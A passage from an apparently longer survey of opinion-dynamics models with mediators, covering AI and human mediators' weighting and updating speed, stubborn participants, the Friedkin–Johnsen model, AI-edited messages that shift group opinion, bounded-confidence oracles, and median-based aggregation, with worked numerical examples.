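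At a reliance of 0.1, equal weighting is the best of the three choices. At 0.5 it is worse than no mediator.

### Favouring one group

When both groups rely on the mediator equally, a strong enough tilt towards the majority always makes learning worse, and the damage grows with homophily. Acemoglu and colleagues put the cut-off at α = π²/(π² + 1), which is 0.8 when the majority is twice the size of the minority. The majority's centrality would approach this same value if homophily grew without limit. A mediator above the cut-off therefore gives the majority more weight than any level of homophily could, and moves the consensus further from the plain average.

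With α at 0.9 and the other settings unchanged, the learning gap rises from 0.176 at a homophily of 3 to 0.212 at 10 and 0.227 at 40. Higher homophily makes the majority more central, but it also gives the mediator more power. The mediator's weighting accounts for 65% of the consensus at a homophily of 3 and 94% at 40, because groups that rarely talk to each other exchange opinions mainly through the mediator.

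Tilting towards the minority might seem to be the obvious remedy. Acemoglu and colleagues show that, if people rely on the mediator only a little, this works at intermediate levels of homophily but fails at both extremes. The following figures are for a mediator that gives the minority 60% of the weight, with a reliance of 0.1 and a persistence of 0.5:

| Homophily | Learning gap without the mediator | Learning gap with it |
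|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.070 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.036 |
| 40 | 0.127 | 0.139 |

When the groups mix almost freely, there is hardly any distortion to correct, so the tilt adds distortion. When they barely mix, conversation no longer dilutes the mediator's weighting, so the minority ends up with too much influence. Higher reliance causes the same problem. At a homophily of 3, raising reliance from 0.1 to 0.5 increases this mediator's learning gap from 0.008 to 0.148.

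A designer who wants to correct for a dominant majority therefore needs to know how much the groups talk to each other and how much they rely on the mediator. The designer can't learn either from the opinions people submit.

### How fast the mediator updates

Designers usually won't know these things, so Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether any mediator weights are safe to use without knowing them. They define a robust improvement as one that shrinks the learning gap at every level of homophily within some range and for every combination of reliance in the two groups. In their main theorem, they prove that there is a threshold for persistence, ρ*. Some range of weights gives a robust improvement if the mediator updates slowly enough (ρ above ρ*), but no range does if it updates faster.

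The theorem covers ranges of homophily that start above 2π and extend beyond 20π. For a majority twice the size of the minority, that means from above 4 to more than 40. An example with homophily of 41 shows what goes wrong. Without a mediator, this population ends at 0.794. A mediator that weights the groups by population gives these results:

| Reliance | Consensus if ρ = 0.5 | Consensus if ρ = 0.99 |
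|---|---|---|
| Majority 0.1, minority 0.9 | 0.863 | 0.682 |
| Majority 0.9, minority 0.1 | 0.438 | 0.655 |

With faster updating, the mediator makes both results worse, but in opposite directions. The group that relies less on the mediator changes its opinion more slowly, so the mediator keeps averaging in that nearly unchanged opinion and passing it to the other group. Lowering the majority's weight would improve the first result and worsen the second. With very slow updating, both results are close to 0.667.

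Acemoglu and colleagues argue that slow updating helps by weakening a feedback loop, so that the mediator takes in less of the distortion it has helped to spread. They connect the danger of fast updating to model collapse, the deterioration of AI models trained on other models' output. The formula also suggests a more specific explanation, which is that a very slow mediator in effect averages everyone's opinions before they talk and keeps repeating the result until they accept it. If everyone has the same reliance β, the mediator's first output accounts for a share β/(β + 1 − ρ) of the consensus, where a higher ρ means slower updating. When β is 0.5, that share is 50% at a ρ of 0.5 and 98% at a ρ of 0.99.

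This works only if the poll is good. In the earlier population, with a homophily of 3 and reliance of 0.5, a mediator that gives the majority 90% of the weight ends at 0.843 when ρ is 0.5 and at 0.898 when ρ is 0.99. Slow updating preserves the mediator's mistake here. It would also preserve the effects of any discussion before the first summary, so the theorem's favorable result depends on collecting opinions before people influence one another. The Habermas Machine does this by asking participants to write their opinions privately at the start.

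The proof shows that the threshold is never below 0.5. For a majority twice the size of the minority and homophily anywhere from just over 4 to 41, the proof's bounds put it at about 0.98. A mediator that slow would need 34 rounds to replace half of its original output, far more than any normal deliberation has. Capping homophily at 10 would still leave the threshold at about 0.9. A mediator that writes a fresh summary of current opinions every round is well below both figures.

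However, a mediator doesn't necessarily do harm below the threshold. It fails the test of robust improvement if it makes things even slightly worse in a single extreme case. The result depends on cases where the majority ignores the mediator, or relies on it completely while the minority ignores it. A homophily of 41 is also extreme, since majority members would give the minority only about 1% of their attention. Acemoglu and colleagues note that their homophily conditions simplify the proof and aren't strictly necessary.

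Knowing more about the group changes the conclusion. If homophily were known to be 3, then at every updating speed some weights would help no matter which group relied on the mediator more. If reliance were also known to be 0.5 in both groups, fast updating would leave more room for error than slow updating. The majority weights that help would range from 0.48 to 0.737 with fast updating (ρ = 0.1), but only from 0.59 to 0.737 with slow updating (ρ = 0.99). A fast mediator has less influence on the consensus, so mistakes in its weights matter less. The theorem is therefore a reason to avoid using one set of weights for groups the designer knows little about, but it gives no general reason to prefer slow mediators.

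### One mediator or several

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global mediator with several local ones, such as community newspapers or AI models that specialise in one subject. The majority is informed about one of two topics and the minority about the other. Each local mediator covers one topic and averages only the opinions of the group informed about it, which relies on that mediator more than the other group does. The global mediator uses the same weights for both topics, and each group relies on it as much for one topic as for the other.

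The efficient answer on each topic is now the informed group's average, which the model sets to 1, while the uninformed group starts at 0. The table uses the same population as before, with homophily 3 and persistence 0.5. Reliance on the global mediator is 0.5 throughout. Reliance on each local mediator is 0.5 in the informed group and 0.25 in the uninformed group.

| | Gap on the majority's topic | Gap on the minority's topic |
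|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 0.263 | 0.737 |
| One global mediator, weighted by population | 0.309 | 0.691 |
| Two local mediators | 0.101 | 0.310 |

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, local mediators always reduce the gap on both topics, and that replacing them with a global mediator makes learning worse on at least one. If the global mediator leaves the majority with a share w of the final influence, the gap is 1 − w on the majority's topic and w on the minority's, so the two gaps always add up to 1. They also add up to 1 without any mediator. Local mediators reduce both gaps and so bring the total below 1, which means the global mediator must leave a larger gap than they do on at least one topic.

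This argument relies heavily on the model's setup. In the model, someone has already worked out which group is informed about each topic and assigned a mediator to it, while the global mediator must keep the same weights across topics. A single system that could change its weights by topic could reproduce the local results, so the advantage comes from weighting people by what they know, which doesn't require separate systems.

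If the mediator for the majority's topic averaged the minority's opinions instead, with everyone's reliance unchanged, the gap on that topic would be 0.667, more than twice as large as with no mediator. In this example, matching the mediator to the right group matters much more than the assumption that informed people rely on their local mediator more than others do. Swapping the two groups' reliance on a correctly matched mediator raises the gap only from 0.101 to 0.130.

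In a real consultation, finding out who is informed may be the hardest part. Residents know more than outsiders about traffic on their street, but it is less clear who has the best information about a proposed tax.

### What the learning gap leaves out

Because the model assumes that everyone's signal is equally good and that errors are independent, the choice of weights often makes little difference in large groups. If the majority has 200 members and the minority 100, individual errors mostly cancel within each group, so both averages start close to the truth and to each other. Even the badly weighted mediator that gives the majority 84.3% of the influence would increase the consensus's typical error by only about 7% over the plain average. Starting the majority at 1 and the minority at 0 makes influence easy to track, but the averages of unbiased groups this large would rarely differ by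 much compared with a typical individual error.

Large groups are more likely to differ widely when their members share sources or mistakes, and the plain average may then be the wrong benchmark. In the extreme case, if everyone in each group repeats one source and the two groups' sources are equally reliable, the best estimate would be 0.5, halfway between the groups. The mediator that weights the groups equally and ends at 0.583 would then do better than the one that weights them by population and ends at 0.691, reversing the earlier ranking.

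On a policy question, 0.667 represents only equal influence for every person. People could reasonably prefer another standard, such as extra protection for a minority that the decision affects most.

The paper also contains no data, so it shows what follows from particular values of α, β and ρ, but not which values real mediators and their users have. Reliance is fixed in the model, so people never start to ignore a mediator whose summaries keep misrepresenting them. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest extending the model so that reliance responds to experience, and propose experiments to test how much changing the mediator weights matters in practice.

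### Predictions and recommendations that respond to opinions

A system can push people towards agreement without giving them all the same summary. *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops* (Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner, 2026) models a platform that predicts each person's opinion and shows them content based on the prediction. People then talk to one another, and the platform retrains on the opinions they express. Everyone can keep giving some weight to the opinion they brought to these conversations, so without the platform, disagreement can last forever.

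Suppose two friends have underlying opinions of 1 and 0. In conversation, each puts half their weight on the opinion they came with and half on what the other currently thinks. Without a platform, they settle at 0.667 and 0.333, a gap of 0.333. Now suppose a platform predicts each friend's opinion from what they said last time, and each comes to the next conversation with a mixture of their underlying opinion and the prediction. The gap shrinks to 0.2 if the prediction makes up half of the mixture, and to about 0.05 if it makes up 90%.

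Once the friends' opinions settle, the platform's predictions are exactly right. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* (2026), a summary by two of the paper's authors, emphasises that even perfectly accurate predictions make opinions more alike. Each prediction includes the effect of the friends' last conversation, so they start the next one with less of their original disagreement.

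Wu and colleagues also show that the platform can spread influence to people it has no data on. It predicts their opinions from those of the people it does observe, so someone who never listens to their peers may still absorb those peers' views through the predictions. When people are highly susceptible to the platform, this can bring the whole population to a consensus even if peer influence occurs only among the people it observes. These results don't establish whether the consensus is accurate.

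*Social Learning under Platform Influence* (Candogan, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) reaches a different result for a platform that tries to maximise engagement. Opinions run from −1 to +1, with one media outlet at each end. The platform shows each person content from the outlet closer to their current opinion. In the simplest version of the model, two people influence each other with strength a, and the platform influences both with strength b.

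If the two people stay on opposite sides of the midpoint, they settle at b/(2a + b) and −b/(2a + b), where the pull of the outlet balances the pull of the other person. The final gap is 2b/(2a + b), however far apart they started. When a and b are equal, the gap is two thirds of a point. A stronger platform keeps them further apart. Candogan and colleagues prove that two large, densely connected groups behave approximately the same way, and that fewer links between the groups also widen the gap.

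If one person's influence pulls the other across the midpoint, the platform shows both the same outlet and they converge to its position. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, people who start at −0.1 and 0.9 both end at +1, a more extreme opinion than either held at the start.

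## Participants and mediators that do not move

The media outlets in Candogan and colleagues' model never change position, and that alone can keep people apart or draw them to an extreme. One participant who never moves can have a similar effect on a mediated group. Suppose a mediator's summary is the simple average of ten people's opinions. Nine people start at 0 and move halfway to the summary each round, while the tenth stays at 1.

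When the nine are at x, the summary is at 0.9x + 0.1, so they move to 0.95x + 0.05. Their distance from 1 shrinks by 5% each round, and after t rounds they are at 1 − 0.95ᵗ.

| Rounds | The nine | Mediator's summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 14 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| 45 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The holdout eventually gets all the influence, as Cara did when only she refused to move, even though the holdout has only a tenth of the mediator's weight. The nine reach the plain average of the starting opinions, 0.1, after about two rounds and then move past it.

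A smaller mediator weight slows the others' movement toward the holdout but doesn't prevent it. Each round, the others cover a share αβ of the remaining distance, where α is the holdout's mediator weight and β is everyone else's reliance. With one holdout in a group of 100, that share is 0.5%, so the others move only about 1% of the way in two rounds and need 138 rounds to get halfway. The outcome of a short process therefore depends much more on the weight than on the fixed point. The Habermas Machine showed its participants an initial statement and one revision, which is too few rounds for a lone holdout to gain much more than a fair share of influence. A consultation that updated its summary every day for months would be more vulnerable to a holdout.

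The mediator's memory also affects how fast the nine move and where they stop. If it has a persistence of 0.9, each summary is mostly the previous one, and the nine take about 75 rounds instead of about 14 to halve their distance from 1, but they still converge to 1. If the mediator instead gives half the weight in every summary to what people said at the start, the nine stop at 0.18. The Habermas Machine does something similar by using the original opinions again when it drafts the revision.

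People may also become more stubborn as a discussion goes on, as *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* (2018) assumes in its model. If the nine halve their reliance after every round, they never move past 0.10.

### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

Most people are neither immovable nor completely open. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's model, published in 1990, covers the cases in between by adding each person's starting opinion to DeGroot's average:

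xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ)·(Tᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + Tᵢₙxₙ(t))

Here λᵢ is person i's stubbornness. At 0 the person follows DeGroot's rule, and at 1 they never move. Stubbornness pulls a person back toward their starting opinion in every round, however long the discussion lasts, whereas low reliance only makes them move slowly.

Solving for the fixed point gives:

x* = Vx(0), where V = (I − (I − Λ)T)⁻¹Λ

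Λ is the matrix with everyone's stubbornness on the diagonal. Each row of V sums to 1, so everyone ends at a weighted average of the group's starting opinions, but the weights can differ from person to person. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017) show in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* that the group converges to these averages if everyone is either somewhat stubborn or hears, directly or indirectly, from someone who is. *Intransigence or compromise* links several such discussions in sequence, with votes in between.

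Disagreement lasts unless all the group's stubborn members started with the same opinion. If the group reached a consensus at c, each person's update would have to satisfy λᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ)c = c. For anyone with any stubbornness (λᵢ > 0), that is true only if they started at c.

Take the trio that talked without a mediator, in which Ben and Cara each listened to Ann and themselves. Ben started at 1 and the other two at 0. If all three are equally stubborn, they end up here:

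| Stubbornness | Ann | Ben | Cara | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

A stubbornness of 0.2 is enough to preserve a third of the original gap between Ben and Cara.

Because people no longer end at the same opinion, Friedkin defines a person's final influence as the average weight of their starting opinion in everyone's final opinions. Only Ben started at 1, so the last column of the table gives his influence. It rises from his centrality, 0.25, to an equal share of one third, while Ann's falls from 0.5 to one third. Equal stubbornness therefore makes people's influence more equal but keeps their final opinions further apart.

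Proskurnikov and Tempo also describe the fixed point as a Nash equilibrium. Each person incurs a penalty for departing from their starting opinion and another for disagreeing with the people they listen to. At the fixed point, nobody can lower the weighted sum of their own penalties by changing their opinion while everyone else keeps theirs. The group's total penalty is generally higher than it could be.

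Even very slight stubbornness can matter if it is uneven. *Asymptotic analysis of the Friedkin-Johnsen model* (2018) shows that when everyone's stubbornness is close to zero, opinions end up very close together, but generally at a different value from DeGroot's consensus. If Ann and Cara have a stubbornness of 0.01 and Ben 0.03, all three end between 0.48 and 0.52 instead of at 0.25. Over a long enough discussion, the result depends on the ratio between these small numbers, and Ben's is three times the others'. Opinions take about 46 rounds to drift half the distance, so a group that talked for ten rounds would still be much nearer to DeGroot's prediction.

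Stubbornness may also fade. Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2024) prove in *Friedkin-Johnsen Model With Diminishing Competition* that if everyone is equally stubborn and their stubbornness fades to zero, the group still reaches DeGroot's consensus, but more slowly. If stubbornness differs between people, the group's final opinions may differ from that consensus.

In a caucus, where people hear only the mediator, the fixed point has a simpler form. The summary a must satisfy a = Σαᵢ(λᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ)a), which gives:

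a = (α₁λ₁x₁(0) + … + αₙλₙxₙ(0)) / (α₁λ₁ + … + αₙλₙ)

A participant's influence on the final summary is thus proportional to their mediator weight times their stubbornness. If everyone is equally stubborn, the stubbornness cancels out and the summary stays at the weighted average of the starting opinions. Each person's final opinion is then λ times as far from the summary as their starting opinion was.

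Under the formula, the nine could have resisted the holdout by staying slightly attached to their own starting views. If each of them has a stubbornness of 0.1, the summary settles at 0.53 and the nine at 0.47, which cuts the holdout's influence by almost half.

### Several people who never move

When two or more people hold different opinions and refuse to change them, the group can't reach a consensus. Proskurnikov and Tempo illustrate the possible outcomes with a four-person network that Friedkin and Johnsen used. The table shows where the four people end up, with opinions rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

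| Person | Start | Only person 3 is stubborn | Person 3 never moves, others partly stubborn | Persons 2 and 3 never move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

In the middle case, the others have a stubbornness between 0.2 and 0.3, and they all move towards person 3's position without reaching it. In the last case, persons 1 and 4 start at opposite ends of the scale but finish almost together. Their starting opinions no longer affect their final positions, which depend only on the share of what they hear that comes, directly or indirectly, from each of the two people who never move.

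Ghaderi and Srikant (2012), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, compare a group with some immovable members to an electrical circuit. The immovable people are points held at a fixed voltage, and everyone else's opinion is the voltage at their place in the circuit. They also consider where an advertiser should plant committed supporters to spread an opinion quickly. People with many contacts are generally good choices because they put more of the network in direct touch with a supporter.

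These groups settle because everyone averages all their contacts' opinions at once. If people meet one at a time instead, their opinions may never settle. *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (2010) proves that immovable people with competing opinions cause both lasting disagreement and endless fluctuation among everyone else. Suppose Ben repeatedly meets either Ann, who is always at 1, or Cara, who is always at 0, chosen at random with equal probability. Each time, he moves halfway towards that person's opinion. His opinion keeps changing, and in the long run it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If a mediator gave him the average of both opinions each round, he would settle at 0.5.

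The voter model is a cruder version in which each person is either for or against and copies the opinion of a randomly chosen contact. According to *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents*, Yildiz and colleagues (2013) studied where to place stubborn people in such a network for the greatest effect. In the voter model, Ben would keep switching sides, and the averaging model's 0.5 would be the share of time he spends in favour. A single survey of a group like this would record each person's opinion at an arbitrary moment.

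### Forceful people who sometimes listen

Few people are immovable. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi (2009), in *Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks*, study "forceful" people, who usually influence others without changing their own minds but are occasionally influenced themselves. In the model, people meet in random pairs. When two ordinary people meet, both adopt the average of their opinions. A forceful person may instead pull the other person towards their own opinion and keep that opinion unchanged.

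This occasional listening is enough to guarantee a consensus. If no one is forceful, the consensus is exactly the average of the starting opinions, regardless of who meets whom. Forceful people make the consensus depend on the order of the meetings, so the same group could reach a different one if it started again.

How much forceful people distort the expected result depends on the network around them. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi measure the distance between the expected final influences and equal influence. They prove that this distance is at most the share of meetings that are forceful, divided by 1 minus the network's second eigenvalue. This limit is low in a well-mixed network, where disagreement fades quickly, because the rest of the group moderates a forceful person's opinion before it spreads far. In a divided network, a forceful person may hear mainly from people they have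 already influenced.

An example with six people in two clusters of three shows how much location matters. In half of their meetings, one forceful person influences a particular contact without listening. If that contact is in the other cluster, each member of the forceful person's cluster has 20.8% of the expected influence, and each member of the other cluster has 12.5%. The forceful person's two companions gain as much as the forceful person does because the three pool their opinions before passing them on. If the contact is in the same cluster, the forceful person has 19.7%, the contact has 13.7%, and the other four have 16.7% each, an equal share.

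A mediator that takes input from everyone and reports back to everyone makes a group well mixed, which limits the influence of people who listen only a little. If the holdout in the group of ten has a reliance of 0.1 and the others 0.5, the group ends at 0.36 instead of 1. In a group of 1,000, the same person would have only about 0.5% of the final influence. Someone who never moves would eventually have all the influence even in a group that large, but the others would need nearly 1,400 rounds to get halfway to that person's position.

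### A mediator with a fixed lean

The participants may all be open to persuasion while the mediator is not. Tsirtsis and colleagues model this possibility in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. Their AI system edits the messages people send one another, as a tool for polishing social media posts would. People follow the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, except that instead of a contact's opinion x they perceive an altered version:

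f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

The system pulls every opinion towards ν, the one position it leaves unchanged. The fidelity, m, is the share of the original opinion that survives. If m is 0.9 and ν is 0.8, a message at 0.4 comes out at 0.44. Putting f into the Friedkin–Johnsen rule splits each person's next opinion into three parts:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ)m·(average of contacts' opinions) + (1 − λᵢ)(1 − m)ν

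The last part has the same effect on the person as an extra contact who is always at ν, so Tsirtsis and colleagues call the AI system an "invisible neighbor." Everyone has this neighbor without having chosen to listen to it.

The same calculation applies to a mediator that writes one summary, because moving each opinion 10% of the way to ν and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first and then moving the average 10% of the way to ν. In the group of ten, the mediator's summary was 0.9x + 0.1 because one participant was stuck at 1. If that participant were removed and the mediator instead moved its summary of the other nine 10% of the way to 1, it would write the same summaries, and the nine would follow the same path.

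Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the final shift in the group's average opinion with the one-off bias, which is the average change the system makes if it edits everyone's starting opinion once. If the starting average is μ₀, the one-off bias is (1 − m)(ν − μ₀). The comparison is simple if everyone has the same stubbornness, λ, and everyone receives as much attention as they give. Under the second condition, which makes T "doubly stochastic", the average of what people hear is the average of the whole group, so the group's average opinion μ follows its own equation:

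μ(t+1) = λμ₀ + (1 − λ)(mμ(t) + (1 − m)ν)

Without the AI system, m is 1 and the average stays at μ₀. With it, setting μ(t+1) equal to μ(t) and subtracting μ₀ gives:

final shift = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × one-off bias

The fraction is the amplification factor. The table shows it for a group with a starting average of 0.4, m = 0.9 and ν = 0.8. The one-off bias is 0.04.

| Stubbornness | Amplification factor | Final average |
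|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | 9.1 | 0.76 |
| Approaching 0 | 10 | 0.80 |

The bias builds up because someone who has moved slightly towards ν writes their next message from that position, and the system edits that message too. Stubbornness, λ, limits this by pulling people back towards an opinion the system never influenced. The final shift exceeds the one-off bias only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. When m is 0.9, this requires λ to be below about 0.47. At a stubbornness of 0.1, the group that began slightly against the proposal ends up slightly in favour.

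As stubbornness approaches 0, the group ends at ν regardless of its initial opinions. With a completely open group, raising the mediator's fidelity to 0.99 only slows the movement to ν, so that covering half the distance takes 69 rounds instead of about seven. But in a group with a stubbornness of 0.1, the same increase in fidelity cuts the final shift from 0.19 to 0.03.

Short discussions reduce the problem here as well. After each round, a share m(1 − λ) of the remaining shift is left. With a stubbornness of 0.1 and a fidelity of 0.9, the shift after two rounds is 1.6 times the one-off bias, about a third of its eventual size. Measuring how much an AI system changes a text once therefore gives a fair estimate of its effect in a brief session, but a poor one for a platform that people use every day.

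The formula can be wrong when its two conditions fail. In the trio, where Ann gets more attention than she gives, it predicts a shift of 2.9 times the one-off bias for a stubbornness of 0.2, a fidelity of 0.9 and a ν of 0.8. The actual shift is 3.4 times that bias. Without the AI system, Ann's influence had lowered the average from 0.33 to 0.27, further from ν. Tsirtsis and colleagues give a general equation that covers such cases. In it, each person's shift depends on how far ν is from what their contacts would have told them anyway, and the shift spreads from person to person through the network.

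### Simulations on real social networks

Real networks meet neither condition exactly, and real language models don't pull every opinion by the same proportion. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore estimated f from the edits that Gemma 3, one of Google's open-weight models, made to human-written texts on contested topics. They then simulated opinion change on three real networks:

| Network | Users | Connections |
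|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 4,039 | 88,234 |
| Twitter | 81,306 | 1,768,149 |
| Google Plus | 107,614 | 13,673,453 |

Only the connections came from real users. Each simulated user had a stubbornness close to a chosen average and a starting opinion near either 0.25 or 0.75. A chosen share of users always posted the AI-edited version of their opinion, and the rest posted theirs unedited. Each simulation ran for 100 rounds and was repeated 20 times with different random draws.

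In the main example, on abortion, 40% of Twitter users started out in favour and the average stubbornness was 0.3. Without AI editing, the average opinion stayed on the "against" side. It became more favourable as more users adopted AI editing, because the model's edits leaned in favour. Topics where the edits leaned more strongly also had larger shifts in the same direction.

With 60% of users adopting the tool, the final shift on abortion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. It grew as users became less stubborn, in line with the formula. It was largest when starting opinions were almost evenly split and the AI system favoured the slightly smaller side. The other two networks gave similar results.

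The ratio of 8.9 is the highest over a range of settings, and a large multiple of a small bias can still be a small shift. The simulations also assume that people follow the Friedkin–Johnsen rule and that adopters never reject an edit. They show that amplification doesn't depend on the simplifications in the formula, but they can't show how much of it happens among real users.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested two changes to their simulations. In one, people became less stubborn when what they heard was far from their starting opinion, which reduced the AI system's effect. In the other, people used the AI tool less when their own opinion was strong, which increased the effect. The paper doesn't explain these results, which are surprising because the main simulations found larger shifts among less stubborn users and with more use of the tool.

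In the same simulations, some users' opinions kept changing on Twitter and Google Plus, where one user can follow another without being followed back. On Facebook, where connections are mutual, everyone's opinions settled. When stubbornness was high enough, everyone's opinions settled in all three networks.

### When people ignore distant opinions

Bounded-confidence models are variants of DeGroot's model in which people ignore anyone whose opinion is too far from their own. In the best-known version, by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, everyone averages the opinions within a distance ε of their own, and a small ε typically splits the group into clusters.

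Rodrigo (2025) adds an AI mediator to this model in *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles*. The "oracle" reports the average opinion of the whole community and has no information of its own. In the simulations, 500 people start with opinions spread evenly between 0 and 1 on a question whose true answer is 0.8.

If everyone always takes the oracle into account, the clusters merge and the whole community converges to about 0.5. This happened even when people gave the oracle just 1% of the weight. That consensus is wrong by 0.3 because no one in this version has access to the truth. If people listen to the oracle only when it is within ε of their own opinion, separate clusters can survive.

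Rodrigo then lets some people give part of their weight to the truth in every round. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks*, in its second part (2018), notes that such "truth seekers" closely resemble the stubborn people in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Both keep giving weight to a fixed value, but the truth seekers all share the same one.

Without the oracle, a few truth seekers who trust their evidence strongly can fail to persuade the others, because they move to 0.8 so quickly that they leave the range of opinions the others consider. An oracle that everyone takes into account keeps the two groups connected. If people give the oracle enough weight, the whole community can end at 0.8 even when only 5% have access to the truth.

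One holdout brought nine people to 1 by the same process. The oracle passes on the opinion of the few people who don't give way, and everyone else moves toward it. If the 5% had been equally sure of a wrong answer, the community would have ended at that answer instead.

When everyone has access to the truth, the oracle often slows convergence to the true value of 0.8, although Rodrigo expected it to speed convergence up. If people give 1% of their weight to the truth and then give 32% of the total to the oracle, the truth's share falls to 0.68%. In the simulations, participants first converged on the oracle's opinion and then moved slowly together towards the truth.

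Rodrigo also tested an oracle that averages only the truth seekers. It always reached the true value of 0.8, but this made little difference to how close the community came to the truth. When only 5% of people used the oracle, and they did so only if it was close to their own opinion, the community stayed split into clusters even though the oracle had the right answer.

These are simulations with five runs per setting and no network, so they are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it would. They do suggest one way a mediator can make people easier to move. Suppose the nine participants at 0 ignore any opinion more than 0.2 from their own. In direct conversation, the holdout at 1 would have no effect on them. But the mediator's first summary is at 0.1, within their range, and later summaries are never more than 0.1 above the nine's current opinion. The nine would follow the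 summaries all the way to an opinion they would have ignored if they had heard it from the holdout.

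## Mediators that select, take medians or compress instead of averaging

In the models so far, the mediator's output is a weighted average of the group's opinions, sometimes with a lean added. Real mediators rarely compute an average. The Habermas Machine picks a draft by ranked vote, Polis scores statements by their support in each opinion group, and a language model may summarise two opposed camps as a moderate position that neither holds. Only some of the conclusions about averaging apply to these systems.

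### Medians

Suppose five people have opinions of 0, 0, 0, 0.9 and 1. Their mean is 0.38 and their median is 0. If everyone moves halfway to the mediator's summary each round, the group converges to whichever of these the mediator reports. The people at 0.9 and 1 together have 40% of the influence on the final opinion if the mediator reports the mean, and none if it reports the median.

A median doesn't move in response to some changes of opinion and moves too much in response to others. If both supporters soften to 0.5, the mean falls to 0.2 but the median stays at 0. If one opponent switches to 1 instead, the mean rises to 0.58 but the median rises to 0.9.

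In a caucus, the opening median also determines where the group ends up. People move towards the median without passing it, so everyone stays on the same side of it and the median never changes. Participants therefore no longer gain influence by relying less on the mediator or by refusing to move. The holdout at 1 who eventually drew nine people from 0 to 1 would have no effect on them here, because the median of the ten opinions would stay at 0.

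A median gives no such protection against the mediator's own bias. If the mediator moved each reported median 10% of the way to 1, the nine would still end up at 1.

Medians can also be less precise than means on questions of fact. If everyone's error is independent and normally distributed, a large group needs about 57% more people for its median to be as precise as its mean. The median does better when a few people are wildly wrong.

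### When participants take medians

Participants may themselves respond to a weighted median of the opinions they hear, which is a value with at most half the weight below it and at most half above it. Someone who gives weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to opinions of 0, 0.4 and 1 has a weighted average of 0.5 and a weighted median of 0.4. If the highest opinion drops from 1 to 0.5, the average falls to 0.35 and the median stays at 0.4. Supporters of the median model object that averaging makes an opinion more attractive the further away it is.

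*Equilibria and Consensus in Mixed Weighted-Average and Weighted-Median Opinion Dynamics* (Cheng and Mei, 2026) studies networks in which some people take the average of opinions and others take the median, while everyone keeps part of their current opinion each round. Opinions always settle, and the paper identifies exactly which networks guarantee a consensus.

The condition depends on what they call cohesive sets, in which every median-taker gives at least half their weight to members of the set and every averager gives all of theirs. Such a set can keep its opinions within their original range whatever everyone else thinks. The group reaches consensus from every possible set of starting opinions if and only if it doesn't contain two cohesive sets with no members in common. A single cohesive set can't prevent consensus by itself, because the others may come to agree with it.

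One of their examples has two communities, one with two members and one with three. Each person gives a share q of their weight to their own community, split evenly among all its members, including themselves.

| Who takes averages | Values of q that guarantee consensus |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Below 0.5 |
| One member of the community of two | All values between 0 and 1 |
| One member of the community of three | Below 0.75 |
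| Everyone | All values between 0 and 1 |

One averager is enough in the smaller community because that person always gives outsiders some weight, and the remaining member can't form a cohesive set alone. In the larger community, the two remaining members can still give each other half their weight once q reaches 0.75.

When the condition fails, disagreement can persist, but it doesn't always. With five median-takers and q at 0.5, 165 of 200 random starts still led to near-agreement. The outcome depends on the averagers' positions in the network as well as their number. In a six-person network with two averagers, one placement led to consensus, while another narrowed the gap between opinions only from 6.7 points to 3.8.

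The theorem extends to a mediator if it counts as one more member of the network. Suppose everyone in two camps of median-takers gives a share β of their total weight to a mediator that treats all participants equally, and 80% of the rest to their own camp. Each camp can keep its own view as long as 0.8(1 − β) is at least 0.5, so the camps may stay apart for β up to 0.375. In Rodrigo's simulations, where people took averages, giving the AI oracle 1% of the weight was enough to merge the clusters. How much a mediator can unite a divided group therefore depends heavily on how people respond to distant views.

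*Convergence Analysis of Weighted Median Opinion Dynamics with Higher-Order Effects* gives conditions for consensus when some of the people who update by taking medians stay anchored to a fixed position. The result assumes that everyone who is anchored shares the same position, so it doesn't guarantee agreement between people anchored to different ones.

### Control over the options

Even when everyone has an equal vote on the drafts, the mediator can influence the result through what it writes in them. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara hold opinions at 0.8, 0.4 and 0, and rank drafts by how close each one is to their own opinion. The Schulze method then picks the draft closest to Ben, the median participant. If the mediator writes drafts at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the winner is at 0.4. If it writes them at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the winner is at 0.6, even though the participants' opinions and the voting method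 are the same.

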